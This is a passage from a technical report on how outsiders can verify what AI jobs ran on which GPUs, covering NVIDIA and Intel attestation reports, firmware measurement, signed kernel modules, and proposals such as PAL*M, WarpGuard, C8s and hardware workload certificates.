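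The outsider doesn't see any of this. NVIDIA's claims and Intel's sample contain no session number or session start time. If the guest's software restarts J automatically on whatever GPU it finds, the provider could replace U with V at 02:10, put U back at 05:50, and present valid reports from U at 02:00 and 06:00. To prevent that, the program in the guest would have to stop J when a session ends or request a new report whenever a session begins. It could sign its record with a key whose hash is in the CPU quote. The outsider would then have evidence for the whole period, as long as the quote and the driver were sound.

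The guest can also move, since some virtual machines can migrate between servers while running. The 02:00 report could then describe a GPU in a building the guest has left. In Intel's sample, the `tdx_is_migratable` claim is set to false, and an outsider checking J should look for the same value.

### Jobs on many GPUs

A confidential virtual machine can now use more than one B200 GPU, although accounts from 2025 often mention a limit of one. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid ran language models on eight B200 GPUs under TDX, with encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. This setup reduced throughput by about 3% when serving a 229-billion-parameter model on all eight GPUs, and by 10 to 13% in training.

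Each of the eight GPUs has its own SPDM session, so premises 3 and 4 have to hold for each GPU separately. A report from one GPU provides no evidence about the other seven. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in a request, so one request can cover the whole server.

The proof must also account for traffic between GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, the guest splits it across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink at every step. Kostal and colleagues' draft assumes that each GPU keeps the secrets it receives to itself, with no sharing over NVLink allowed. The draft therefore suits a guest whose GPUs work separately, but not yet the jobs that Asad and Grunseid ran or most uses of the largest models.

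Training runs use many servers. With eight GPUs per server, one snapshot of a 10,000-GPU run would require 1,250 CPU quotes and 10,000 GPU reports. Taking a snapshot every ten minutes from 02:00 to 06:00 would produce 25 snapshots and 250,000 GPU reports. Software can check that many reports, but they would show only that each guest had its own GPUs, not that the 1,250 guests were working on the same job.

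The equipment between the servers can also supply some evidence. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes SPDM attestation for its network cards and its newest NVLink switch chip. This attestation covers the devices' identity and firmware but does not record which guests exchanged data through them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder to handle in confidential mode. To link the evidence from a whole training run, each guest would have to check the others' quotes before exchanging data with them. Otherwise, a single guest with a dishonest driver could bring in GPUs that are never counted.

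## Whether the evidence identifies the program and the model

An H100's attestation report cannot identify which process, container or model was running on the GPU at a given time, because the report's measurements cover only the GPU's firmware and configuration. If the provider ran J on U until 04:00 and a different model after that, U's measurements at 02:00 and 06:00 would be identical.

NVIDIA can publish reference values for its own firmware, but J's program and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) reach U later, as data sent from the guest. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by NVIDIA engineers and university researchers, points out that the software that loads routines onto the GPU never verifies that a routine is the intended one. Evidence about the job therefore has to come from the CPU's side, where the program and weights pass through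 the guest's memory on their way to the GPU.

### From the guest's hash to a signed answer

Suppose J runs in a confidential virtual machine that contains a small measuring program, and the outsider has read that program's source code. The evidence for J then takes six steps:

1. As the guest starts, the CPU hashes its initial contents, including the measuring program. Call this hash G.
2. The measuring program creates a key pair and keeps the private key in the guest's encrypted memory. P is the hash of the public key.
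3. It loads J's container and weights into the same memory and hashes them there, which gives C and W.
4. It requests an attestation report from U and hashes it, which gives R.
5. The outsider sends a nonce, N. The measuring program combines everything into one value and gives it to the CPU, which signs it together with G in the CPU quote:

`D = H(C || W || P || R || N)`

6. J runs. The guest signs each answer with its private key, along with a hash of the prompt and a running number.

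The combined value is necessary because the five 32-byte items total 160 bytes, and the quote has room for only 64. The provider sends the five items separately, and the outsider recomputes D from them.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| G | The CPU | Which software started in the guest |
| C | The measuring program | Which container it loaded |
| W | The measuring program | Which weights it loaded |
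| P | The measuring program | Which signatures to accept on J's answers |
| R | The measuring program | Which GPU report it received |
| N | The outsider, who chose it | The CPU signed the quote after the outsider sent the nonce |
| D | The CPU | Nobody has changed C, W, P, R or N since the CPU signed |
| Signature on each answer | The guest's private key | This guest gave this answer to this prompt |

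The CPU measures only G and signs whatever value the guest supplies for D, so the measuring program could hash one model and run another. The outsider can rule this out only by reading the measuring program, working out what G should be and comparing that with the value in the quote. The program also has to hash the copy of the weights in protected memory, because the provider could replace a file on disk after the program hashed it. It must not load a second model under the same key, or W would describe only the model that was present when the CPU signed.

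Because the answers carry running numbers, an outsider who receives answers 1, 2 and 4 can tell that the provider has withheld answer 3. But the guest could sign an answer it fetched from another server, so the outsider also has to check which network connections the software allows.

### Programs that load after the guest starts

In step 3, the container arrives after the CPU has computed G. This is normal in Kubernetes, where a server starts before it downloads the container it will run. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes that by default places each pod, a small group of containers, in its own confidential virtual machine. This version offers three ways to control which container the guest accepts, each relying on something that G covers.

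The first is a list of permitted container hashes built into the guest. If the list has one entry, the outsider can tell from G alone which container the guest can run, but every change to the list requires a new guest configuration. The second method builds in a customer's public key, and the guest accepts any container the customer signed. C8s uses this by default on platforms with many customers, since a customer can then deploy new programs without a new configuration. A tenant can be sure that the provider has not slipped in another program, but the method is much less useful to a government checking a company's own job, because it shows only that the company approved its own software. The third method encrypts the container and releases the key only to guests that pass attestation, which protects the container's contents but doesn't prove which container is running.

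C8s can release the key to a model's weights in the same way. A service checks that the guest's hash is on an approved list, that the container is authorised, and that this combination of guest and container may receive the key. In the recommended arrangement, the owner of the weights runs a second service that checks the attestation independently and encrypts the key so that only that guest can read it. The owner then knows which program received the weights. An outsider still needs W, because a program that can decrypt one model may also have another one.

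C8s also encrypts all traffic leaving a pod and allows it to go only to verified destinations. The outsider would have to check the list of those destinations as well.

Months later, an auditor who looks at J may have trouble finding out what the approved list contained, because the service that enforces the list publishes only the current version and the one before it. Asad and colleagues leave a permanent public history to future work. The boundary of the confidential virtual machine also matters. If each pod has its own confidential virtual machine, U belongs to one pod for as long as that pod runs. C8s also allows a whole server to be one confidential virtual machine. Several pods can then take turns on U, and U's report would be the same for all of them.

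The paper contains no speed tests. It estimates that each pod in its own virtual machine needs a few hundred megabytes of extra memory, and that a cloud provider takes tens of seconds to start one. It notes that CPUs can't produce quotes fast enough for every request to get one. The scheme for J avoids this by using one quote to establish a key and then signing thousands of answers with that key.

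### What a hash reveals about a model

If J used a model that anyone can download, the outsider can hash the public file and compare the result with W. If the model is secret, the outsider has nothing to compare W with, so the company could say that J used a small, harmless model and the outsider couldn't use W to check.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, address this by attesting the earlier stages of a model's life as well. Their system runs in an Intel TDX guest with an H100 and puts hashes of an operation's inputs and outputs into the CPU quote when the operation ends. For a single answer, the quote covers the prompt, the model, the response and the tokenizer (the component that converts text into numbers). For training, it covers the dataset, the settings and the finished model. Because the model that comes out of one operation goes into the next, the quotes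 form a chain:

| Quote | Hash of the model going in | Other evidence | Hash of the model coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | A | Hash of the dataset | B |
| Evaluation | B | Hash of the test and of the score | None |
| Job J | B | Hashes of the prompts and answers | None |

The outsider learns that J's model came from model A, and what it scored on a known test, without seeing the weights. The chain also helps with quantisation, a common way to save money by storing a model's weights with less precision. The quantised model's hash is unrelated to the original's, so without further evidence an outsider couldn't tell it from a different model. A quote for the quantisation step links the quantised model to the original.

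Training data are harder to hash than weights because they may not fit in the guest's memory. The program reads records from the provider's disk in random order, and the provider could change a record between readings. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, multiplies the hashes together, and keeps the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. Suppose the prime were 11 and three records had hashes 3, 5 and 7. The product would be 105, which leaves a remainder of 6, whatever order the program reads them in. If the provider changed the second record and its hash became 6, the product would be 126, which leaves 5. To catch a provider who swaps two records, the system hashes each record together with its position in the dataset.

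Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol for logical flaws with a program called Tamarin Prover, which confirmed the security goals they had set. But their model treats the guest and the GPU as one unit and leaves out attempts to reassign the GPU. The proof therefore assumes the link between the guest and U, which public documents do not fully settle. The system also lets one party request the operation and pass the quote to another, so an outsider should check who chose the nonce.

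### How much the measurements slow a job down

The table gives PAL*M's running times. "Before" means the same work in a confidential virtual machine without PAL*M's measurements.

| Operation | Before | With PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt to Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 prompts to the same model | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Quantising the same model | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
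| Training GPT-2 with data read from disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Preparing 1% of a text dataset, read from disk | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |

The paper's own percentages are lower because they are the extra time divided by the new total instead of the original time. The paper lists the single prompt at 66%, although the job took three times as long.

Almost all the extra time for the single prompt went into hashing the model's 15 gigabytes, which took 27 seconds, while producing the attestations took less than a second. The system hashes the model once per session, so 50 prompts added hardly more time than one prompt. At the same speed, hashing J's 70 gigabytes of weights would take about two minutes, or 0.9% of a four-hour job. Preparing a dataset slows down the most proportionally, because the computer does very little work on each record, while hashing a record takes about 2.5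 milliseconds whatever the operation.

These tests all used one GPU and models that fit in its memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine in a larger training run could attest its own part of the dataset, but leave the problem of dishonest machines to later research.

### The path a program takes

Even a correct hash identifies only the program that the guest loaded. An attacker who finds a bug in an approved program can make it do something else, and C8s does not protect against this. Control-flow attestation protects against it by recording the order in which a program's blocks of instructions run. A verifier then compares the record with a previously made map of which block may follow which.

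WarpGuard extends this method from CPUs to GPUs. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to record one by one, but NVIDIA GPUs run them in groups of 32, called warps. The threads in a warp execute the same instruction together unless they split up at a branch. WarpGuard writes one 16-byte entry for the warp, or one for each part if it has split. Whenever the CPU program launches a GPU routine, WarpGuard also records a hash of the routine, the number and grouping of its threads, and the place in the CPU program that launched it.

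Recording the place in the program where a routine runs can reveal when one approved routine has been swapped for another. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a different approved model that usually finds no obstacle. Both routines have valid hashes, but only one belongs at that point in the program. They also tested a known attack that overflows a GPU's memory buffer and makes a routine return to the wrong function, which added 10 to a value instead of 1. That function was part of the original code, so a hash of the code would have matched, but WarpGuard detected the jump because it was not on the map.

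The researchers tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. Recording every block slowed eight AI models by factors of 15.5 to 120, while recording only the start of each function slowed them by factors of 1.9 to 6.9. Full recording slowed a set of scientific programs by a factor of 39 on average. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so built-in hardware support could make the method much faster. NVIDIA's GPUs have no such feature that is publicly available.

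For J, a more basic problem than WarpGuard's speed is that it trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software, all of which a provider can change on an ordinary server. The design protects an honest owner from an outside attacker. If WarpGuard ran inside J's confidential virtual machine, the CPU quote would cover that software, but the researchers did not test this setup.

WarpGuard records code but not weights. Two models of the same design and size can run the same routines in the same order, so WarpGuard would not detect it if the provider replaced J's model with another of that kind. It also omits routines that AI frameworks such as PyTorch compile while a program is running. The prototype collects the CPU's record but does not check it, and a person has to compare the launches with the permitted ones by hand. It identifies routines with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash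 function that does not prevent someone from constructing a second routine with the same hash.

### Chips that sign receipts for their work

All these systems let the provider choose which jobs it attests, so a government checking an agreement would still not know what U did for the rest of the day.

Baker and colleagues propose hardware-backed workload certificates, in which the chips sign a statement of how they produced each result. A certificate might state which model produced a text and from which prompt. To prevent the provider from skipping certificates, the chips would need permanent secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware with a valid signature. Owners can often switch secure boot off today. If they couldn't, the approved system software would always be present and would write a certificate for every job.

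The chips would also need to securely store a count of the certificates. If U's counter reads 42 and the provider presents 41 certificates, one is missing. Alternatively, each certificate could record how many GPU-hours the job used. J used four of U's 24 hours, so the provider would have to produce certificates for the other 20 or show that U was idle.

The hardest part is ensuring that the certificate is true. The operator would declare which parts of memory hold the model and the data, and the system software would check this against the code and data it reads. But an operator could disguise a forbidden model as something harmless, for instance by encoding its weights in what looks like ordinary output. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open research problem. An operator could also connect chips that write certificates to others that do not, so the chips would have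 to check one another before exchanging data.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the task to a second chip, called a "guarantee processor". The design, flexHEG, puts this processor and the AI chip in a sealed enclosure that erases the secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, reads the data and instructions that pass, and signs receipts for the work.

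Receipts could help with large training runs, where separate quotes from 1,250 servers do not show that they all worked on the same job. Each guarantee processor would attach a receipt to its intermediate result and pass both to the next. Suppose three devices report 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations toward one model. A final receipt could give the total, 9 × 10²⁰, or only confirm that it was below 10²¹, which would keep the details private. Receipts must also record where each result came from, because simple addition would count work twice if two devices built on the same earlier result. An operator might also try to hide computation by doing it elsewhere and feeding in the results as "training data". Petrie and colleagues think this problem can probably be solved, but they have not solved it.

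The amount of new hardware depends on the version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses changes to software and firmware, hardware added to existing chips, and hardware built into new ones. Adding hardware later is difficult, according to Baker and colleagues, because a device that monitors a single AI chip has to keep up with terabytes of data per second, over connections that are partly proprietary and packaged together with the chip. Traffic between servers is closer to 100 gigabytes per second and easier to reach, but it reveals less about what each chip is doing. Even with a full record of that traffic, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

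So far, developers have built only parts of these proposals. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version of workload certificates from 2023, which doesn't guarantee that every certificate is included. Petrie and colleagues mention a prototype, using existing confidential computing, that tests a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner. Neither paper reports a working flexHEG device. Research on flexHEGs received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders announced an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. If the certificates required new AI chips, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

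## What firmware measurements establish

A chip's attestation reports are only as trustworthy as the firmware that produces them. If the provider could install its own firmware on the chip, it could make the chip report anything. NVIDIA's GPUs have two defences against this. In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next piece of code and runs that code only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next piece of code and records the hash for a verifier to read later.

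Suppose NVIDIA releases firmware version 1, discovers that it lets the host read GPU memory, and fixes the flaw in version 2. The provider then reinstalls version 1 on U before running J. Secure boot allows this because NVIDIA's signature on version 1 is still valid. But measured boot records version 1's hash, so an outsider who reads the report can see that U ran the flawed version.

Measured boot alone would not be enough either. If the provider wrote its own version 3, U would run it and record a hash that no verifier recognises. The outsider would discover this only after requesting a report, and by then version 3 could have copied J's prompts and falsified the measurements of any code it loaded afterwards. Secure boot would prevent this by stopping U from running version 3.

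Version 3 would have more trouble erasing its own hash. A reply in a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, says the H100 stores measurements in hardware registers that code can "extend". Extending a register normally means hashing its old value together with the new measurement, so later code can add to the record but cannot restore an earlier value.

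Some of the records in an attestation report describe the GPU's configuration, because secure boot does not prevent changes that require no new firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the IBM and Ohio State team, points out that someone with access to the host can change the GPU's confidential computing settings while its firmware stays genuine. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes an interface for changing the confidential computing mode, memory error correction and the NVLink configuration, none of which requires new firmware.

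A chip can also block old firmware versions. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that servers using its confidential computing features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier. It is unclear from the note whether the hardware blocks the older versions or NVIDIA only advises against them, so an outsider should still check the firmware version in the attestation report.

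### The start-up chain on a Hopper GPU

Some of an H100's firmware is stored in flash memory on the card. The rest comes with the driver, which sends it to the GPU at start-up as two images. GSP-FMC is a small loader, and GSP-RM is the main control program for the GPU System Processor (GSP).

| Step | What happens | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An external security chip, if the board has one, checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | NVIDIA engineer's forum reply |
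| 2 | FSP's own read-only code checks the same firmware again | NVIDIA engineer's forum reply |
| 3 | The driver puts both GSP images in unprotected memory and tells FSP where to find the loader | Researchers observed it in the driver |
| 4 | FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and starts it | Published descriptions; the check is hidden inside the GPU |
| 5 | The loader copies the control program into GPU memory, checks it and starts it | Published descriptions; the check is hidden inside the GPU |
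| 6 | GSP checks and starts the Secure Processor (SEC2) | The forum reply gives the order; researchers inferred the check |

The external chip in step 1 is Microchip's CEC1736, according to Gu and colleagues. It also controls updates to the flash memory. According to the forum reply, the chip can also attest itself and the contents of the flash memory out of band. An auditor could use this attestation as a second source of evidence about the stored firmware, but it would not cover the images that the driver supplies.

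In steps 4 and 5 of the sequence that Gu and colleagues describe, each stage copies the image first and then checks the copy. This order matters because the images start out in memory that the host can write to. If FSP checked the loader there and copied it afterwards, the host could replace the loader between the check and the copy.

The driver's message to FSP in step 3 contains a hash of the loader, a signature and the public key for checking that signature. A provider could produce all three for its own loader, so FSP must also have a way to verify that the key is NVIDIA's, such as a stored copy or hash of the real key. The Linux documentation does not describe this part of the check.

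Gu and colleagues could follow the driver's side of this exchange by reading the kernel module's published source code. They had to infer what happens inside the GPU, an approach their conference slides describe as "Infer the unknown from the known". They know least about SEC2. In the 2025 paper, they write that the method for installing and updating its firmware is unknown. They speculate that GSP checks SEC2's firmware against a public key stored in the hardware. When a forum user asked how SEC2 and the copy engines work, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that NVIDIA does "not document these further".

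It is unsettled which processor signs attestation reports. According to the forum thread on the root of trust, a part of GSP called the attestation partition signs them, and this partition is separate from the part that handles messages.

### What changes with Blackwell

Sources also disagree about whether SEC2 can start GSP on the newer Blackwell generation. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same sequence for Hopper and Blackwell and rules out any role for SEC2 in starting GSP, unlike on Ampere, where SEC2 ran the program that loaded GSP's firmware. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver suggesting that, from Blackwell onward, SEC2 can start GSP much as FSP does.

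Both accounts could be right if different Blackwell chips start in different ways. A user's fault report, *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, mentions a "SEC2 secure boot timeout" in its title. The GB10 is a Blackwell-family chip for a desktop computer, so the report does not show how a B200 starts.

The order in which GSP and SEC2 start affects how far a flaw could spread. If GSP starts SEC2, a flaw in SEC2's firmware takes effect after GSP's firmware has passed its checks. If SEC2 starts GSP, the same flaw could let an attacker load altered firmware onto GSP and record a false measurement for it. An outsider would therefore need to know which order U uses to assess a security notice about SEC2.

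### Choosing the reference values

NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds each version of the driver and the VBIOS, and the verifier fetches the reference files for the versions in U's report. For example, an H100 owner's log in the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100* lists driver 535.104.05 and VBIOS 96.00.74.00.1a. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the driver's file name as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`. The names of VBIOS files end with the version number without its dots, here `960074001A`, after several codes that the guide does not explain.

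Each file is a signed list of numbered entries. An entry can be active or inactive, and can allow more than one hash. After checking both files, the verifier combines their active entries and reports a conflict if both have an active entry with the same number. In the H100 owner's log, the nonce, the report signature and the driver file's certificate chain all passed their checks.

The next table shows a comparison for U with invented hashes of four characters. Real ones have 96.

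| Record | Hash in U's report | Driver file allows | VBIOS file allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e | Inactive | Match |
| 2 | 40b9 | Inactive | 40b9 | Match |
| 3 | d352 | 8f06 or d352 | Inactive | Match |
| 4 | 0000 | Inactive | Inactive | Not compared |

The verifier sets `measres` to "success" because every active entry matches. If U had run one version but reported another, the verifier would have fetched the wrong files, and the hashes would have differed.

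Outdated firmware can still pass the check because each version is compared with its own reference values. The provider who reinstalled version 1 would therefore get a "success" unless NVIDIA had revoked the certificate for version 1's file. By August 2025, NVIDIA listed 96.00.D9 as the minimum VBIOS for H100s in its single-GPU confidential mode, a much later version than the 96.00.74 in the log. The outsider should set minimum driver and VBIOS versions and check the versions in the NVIDIA claims against them.

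Outsiders also cannot tell what most of the records measure. The entries in NVIDIA's sample file have names such as "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1". A verifier can report that record 3 differs from the reference value, but the file does not show whether that record measures a program, a setting or a fuse. Despite its name, the driver file covers firmware that the driver loads, not the driver itself.

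### When a record does not match

A mismatch can occur even if no one has tampered with the GPU. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off the bad channel with fuses. The GPU keeps working, but the repair changes its measurements. NVIDIA says repaired GPUs may fail attestation with five driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113. Versions 550.127.05 and later handle the repair correctly.

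Suppose U has had this repair, which changes record 3 from d352 to e815, and runs driver 550.90.12. If the driver file allows only 8f06 and d352, the verifier sets `measres` to "fail", even though U's firmware is genuine. After an upgrade to 550.127.05, whose file also allows e815, U passes.

A dishonest provider could use the repair as an excuse for other failures. The outsider can ask for the upgrade and a new report, and if U still fails, the repair does not explain the failure. But a pass after the upgrade does not fully explain the earlier failure, because the upgrade replaces the firmware that the driver loads. If the provider had altered that firmware while J was running, the new report would not show it. So the outsider should keep the original report, which shows whether only one record differed. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's remote result could list the mismatched records, but versions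 2.0 and 3.0 have no claim for them.

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of a mismatch. It advises the user to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and if the failure persists, to stop using the device and tell the machine's owner. This advice makes sense for a tenant with a faulty card, but an inspector who suspects the owner should save the evidence before anyone resets the GPU.

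Other failures have different meanings, as this table shows. The advice about revoked certificates comes from the guide's edition for NVIDIA's Python tools.

| Result | NVIDIA's advice | What an outsider can conclude about U |
|---|---|---|
| A record does not match | Reset and retry, then stop using the device | Its firmware or settings are not in an approved state, or the reference values are incomplete |
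| No reference file exists for the version | Check that NVIDIA supports the version | Nothing yet about whether the firmware is genuine |
| NVIDIA has revoked the reference file's certificate | Change to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked | The firmware may be genuine, but NVIDIA no longer accepts it |
| NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain | Stop using the device and replace it | The outsider can no longer rely on U's signature |

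A new GPU could be genuine and still fail to get a result because the reference file for its firmware is missing. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer pointed out that NVIDIA's service had a reference file for one version of the H200's VBIOS but not for another.

Since July 2023, NVIDIA's revocation service has covered the certificates for H100s and for their reference files. NVIDIA also controls access to its reference values, revocation status and remote verifier, and announced that users would need an account and an access key for them from 15 August 2025. An inspectorate that feared losing access could save the reference files in advance and still check their signatures later, but it would not learn of new revocations after losing access.

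### Genuine firmware that outsiders cannot inspect

If all the checks pass and the hardware that took the measurements is sound, the outsider knows that U loaded firmware for which NVIDIA published reference values. This rules out firmware the provider wrote or altered, but not something harmful that NVIDIA put there itself. NVIDIA has stated that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", a claim that a verifier cannot test by comparing hashes.

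If firmware is open source, an outsider could read the code, build it and check that the result has the published hash. NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel module but distributes the GSP images only as binaries. An outsider can hash those files, but a hash doesn't show what the code does. A government could ask NVIDIA for the source, but it would also need a way to confirm that this source produces the binaries NVIDIA signs.

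Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers in ordinary and confidential computing modes. In ordinary mode, 80.25% of the reads returned an error code. In confidential computing mode, 99.78% returned zero, while 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned values. Outsiders have to leave much of this unexplained, because a zero could mean either that the firewall had hidden a register or that there was nothing at that address, and NVIDIA's open code mentions only some of the GPU's registers.

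The scan only read those fields, so it does not show whether a host could change any of them or whether a change would affect J. It did not find a way to attack the GPU through them. The researchers' H100 also had an older VBIOS than the minimum NVIDIA set in August 2025, and a newer version might expose different fields. The 1,042 fields are best treated as a gap in the documentation.

### Flaws in genuine firmware

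The same study found weaknesses in how NVIDIA's driver and firmware exchange data. To erase a region of GPU memory, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2, which checks the signature before executing them. But SEC2 can only decrypt and verify data, not encrypt it, so the completion signal returns through shared memory unprotected, and a host could tamper with it. Gu and colleagues also recorded 4,394 transfers between the CPU and GSP and found that 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so the timing could reveal a transfer's size. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. These are design weaknesses, so a GPU could have them and still match every reference value.

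Recent security notices describe more serious flaws in a different product, DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer built around the GB10 chip. In November 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council relayed NVIDIA's warning of a critical flaw in SROOT, a GB10 component. The flaw allowed privileged users to reach protected areas of the chip and possibly run their own code there. In August 2026, *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a flaw in DGX Spark's system firmware, rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity. An attacker with privileged access could use it to write outside the intended memory area and possibly run code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists DGX Spark versions before 1.110.13 as affected. NVIDIA credits an outside researcher, Alex Matrosov, with finding the August flaw.

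NVIDIA has shipped firmware with serious errors, and outsiders can find some of them without the source code, though this doesn't show that an H100 has the same flaws. A provider has the same kind of access to its own servers as the privileged user in these notices.

If somebody found a comparable flaw in U's firmware, NVIDIA would have to release a fix, publish reference values for it and revoke the old ones. Revocation matters most to an outsider who relies on `measres`, because a GPU with the old firmware would keep passing until the old values were revoked. NVIDIA may have reason to delay revocation, since it would make attestation fail for every customer who had not yet updated.

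Outsiders have little evidence of how long these steps take. A page on the IETF wiki shows how to request a list of NVIDIA's reference files, but the reply gives their names without dates. An auditor could find out by saving the list every day and comparing the dates when new files appear with the dates of NVIDIA's security bulletins. The memory repair gives a rough indication for a harmless change, because repaired GPUs could fail with five driver versions before NVIDIA released one that accepted them.

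A flaw in the code that takes the measurements would be harder to deal with, because the attacker could run altered firmware while U reported the expected hashes. If the attacker also obtained the attestation key, they could sign false reports without U. A firmware update gives U a new attestation key, so the outsider could reject all reports from the old version. An update would not help if the flaw were in read-only code or had exposed the secret in the fuses.

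### What this adds to the claim about U

Much of the other evidence about U depends on its firmware. The firmware helps produce the signed report, maintains the GPU's end of the encrypted session, and wipes memory and keys before another customer receives the card. If the provider could replace the firmware, U might report that debugging was off while the provider was reading J's data. Matching measurements give the outsider a reason to believe what U reports about itself, as long as nobody has exploited a flaw in the genuine code.

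Timing limits this assurance. According to the published accounts, the GPU measures firmware when it loads. An attacker who exploited a flaw at 03:00 to change code already in memory might not change the recorded hashes. On a server outside confidential computing mode, the provider could also restart U with an older driver at 02:10 and restore the approved one at 05:50, and the reports at 02:00 and 06:00 would both match.

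Firmware measurements cannot identify the job a GPU ran. To connect a particular GPU to a particular job, an outsider also needs evidence about the software on the CPU, starting with the kernel module, which sends the GPU its firmware and work.

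## What shows that the kernel module was unmodified

In 2025, a developer studying the H100's confidential computing features compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module. The GPU still passed attestation, and its "driver" measurements matched NVIDIA's reference values. The developer had assumed those values were hashes of the kernel module, and asked about them in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* According to the reply, the measurements cover firmware that the module loads onto the GPU, and "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

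The GPU could not easily check the kernel module, because the module runs on the CPU. If the module sent the GPU a hash of itself, a modified module could send the original's hash instead.

The kernel module negotiates the session keys and relays every reading from the GPU. A modified module could pass the keys to the provider, who could then read J's prompts on their way to U, and U's report would still be valid. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes an official driver as the root of trust for attesting the GPU. The argument that U did the work therefore depends on an unmodified driver, and evidence that the driver is unmodified has to come from Linux and the CPU.

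### Signatures on modules

Linux can check a signature on each module before loading it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility*, the signature covers the whole module file, and the kernel checks it against public keys that it holds. In enforced mode, the kernel loads only modules with a valid signature. In permissive mode, it rejects a module whose signature does not match but accepts one with no signature, so someone who alters NVIDIA's module only has to remove the old signature to get it loaded. The kernel then marks itself as "tainted", but it doesn't send this mark outside the machine.

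Enforced mode is only as secure as the private keys used to sign modules. By default, building a kernel creates a new key pair, puts the public key in the kernel and leaves the private key in a file on the machine that built it. If the company running J built its own kernel, it could sign a modified module, and the kernel would accept it. The documentation advises destroying the private key or moving it somewhere safe. Doing so protects an honest company against intruders, but an outsider cannot confirm that no copy of the key remains.

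Secure Boot can take this choice away from the company by requiring GPU drivers to have a signature that the company cannot produce. It works like secure boot on the GPU, but checks the signatures on the boot loader and the kernel. Google Cloud recommends switching it on when creating a confidential virtual machine, because the guest then loads only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution, such as Ubuntu.

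However, the host may be able to change which keys Secure Boot trusts. A virtual machine usually stores these keys in NVRAM, a small settings memory that the host supplies. QEMU is a widely used program for running virtual machines. Its manual, *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, warns that the CPU does not measure NVRAM for guests protected by AMD's SEV technology, and that using firmware that relies on NVRAM is not secure. A host that added its own key to NVRAM could make Secure Boot accept its own kernel.

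Checking a module's signature when it loads does not help much if an administrator can rewrite the kernel afterwards. Lockdown, a Linux feature since version 5.4, blocks many ways to do this. Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists the blocked methods, including direct access to kernel memory, direct access to devices' memory over PCI, and kprobes, a tool for inserting code into a running kernel. Lockdown also requires module signatures. It switches on automatically on many machines that start with Secure Boot, but Gentoo leaves it off by default, according to Gentoo Wiki's *Kernel Lockdown*.

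All these checks happen inside the guest. They can stop a modified module from loading, but they do not produce a report. An outsider first needs evidence that J's guest was running a kernel with these settings.

### What the CPU records

The CPU quote can supply this evidence because it includes hashes of the guest's software. On an Intel TDX server, MRTD is the hash of the guest's initial contents, and four registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record later stages. Software in the guest can extend these registers while it runs. In Google Cloud's TDX guests, MRTD covers only the virtual machine's firmware, the RTMRs cover the rest of the start-up sequence, and users can add their own measurements to RTMR3. An Intel program called the Quoting Enclave then checks and signs the values.

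Extending a register follows the formula

`R_new = H(R_old || m)`

where R_old is the register's current value and m is the hash of the next piece of software. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Linux 6.16 and later let a program extend a register by writing exactly 48 bytes to it, the length of a SHA-384 hash.

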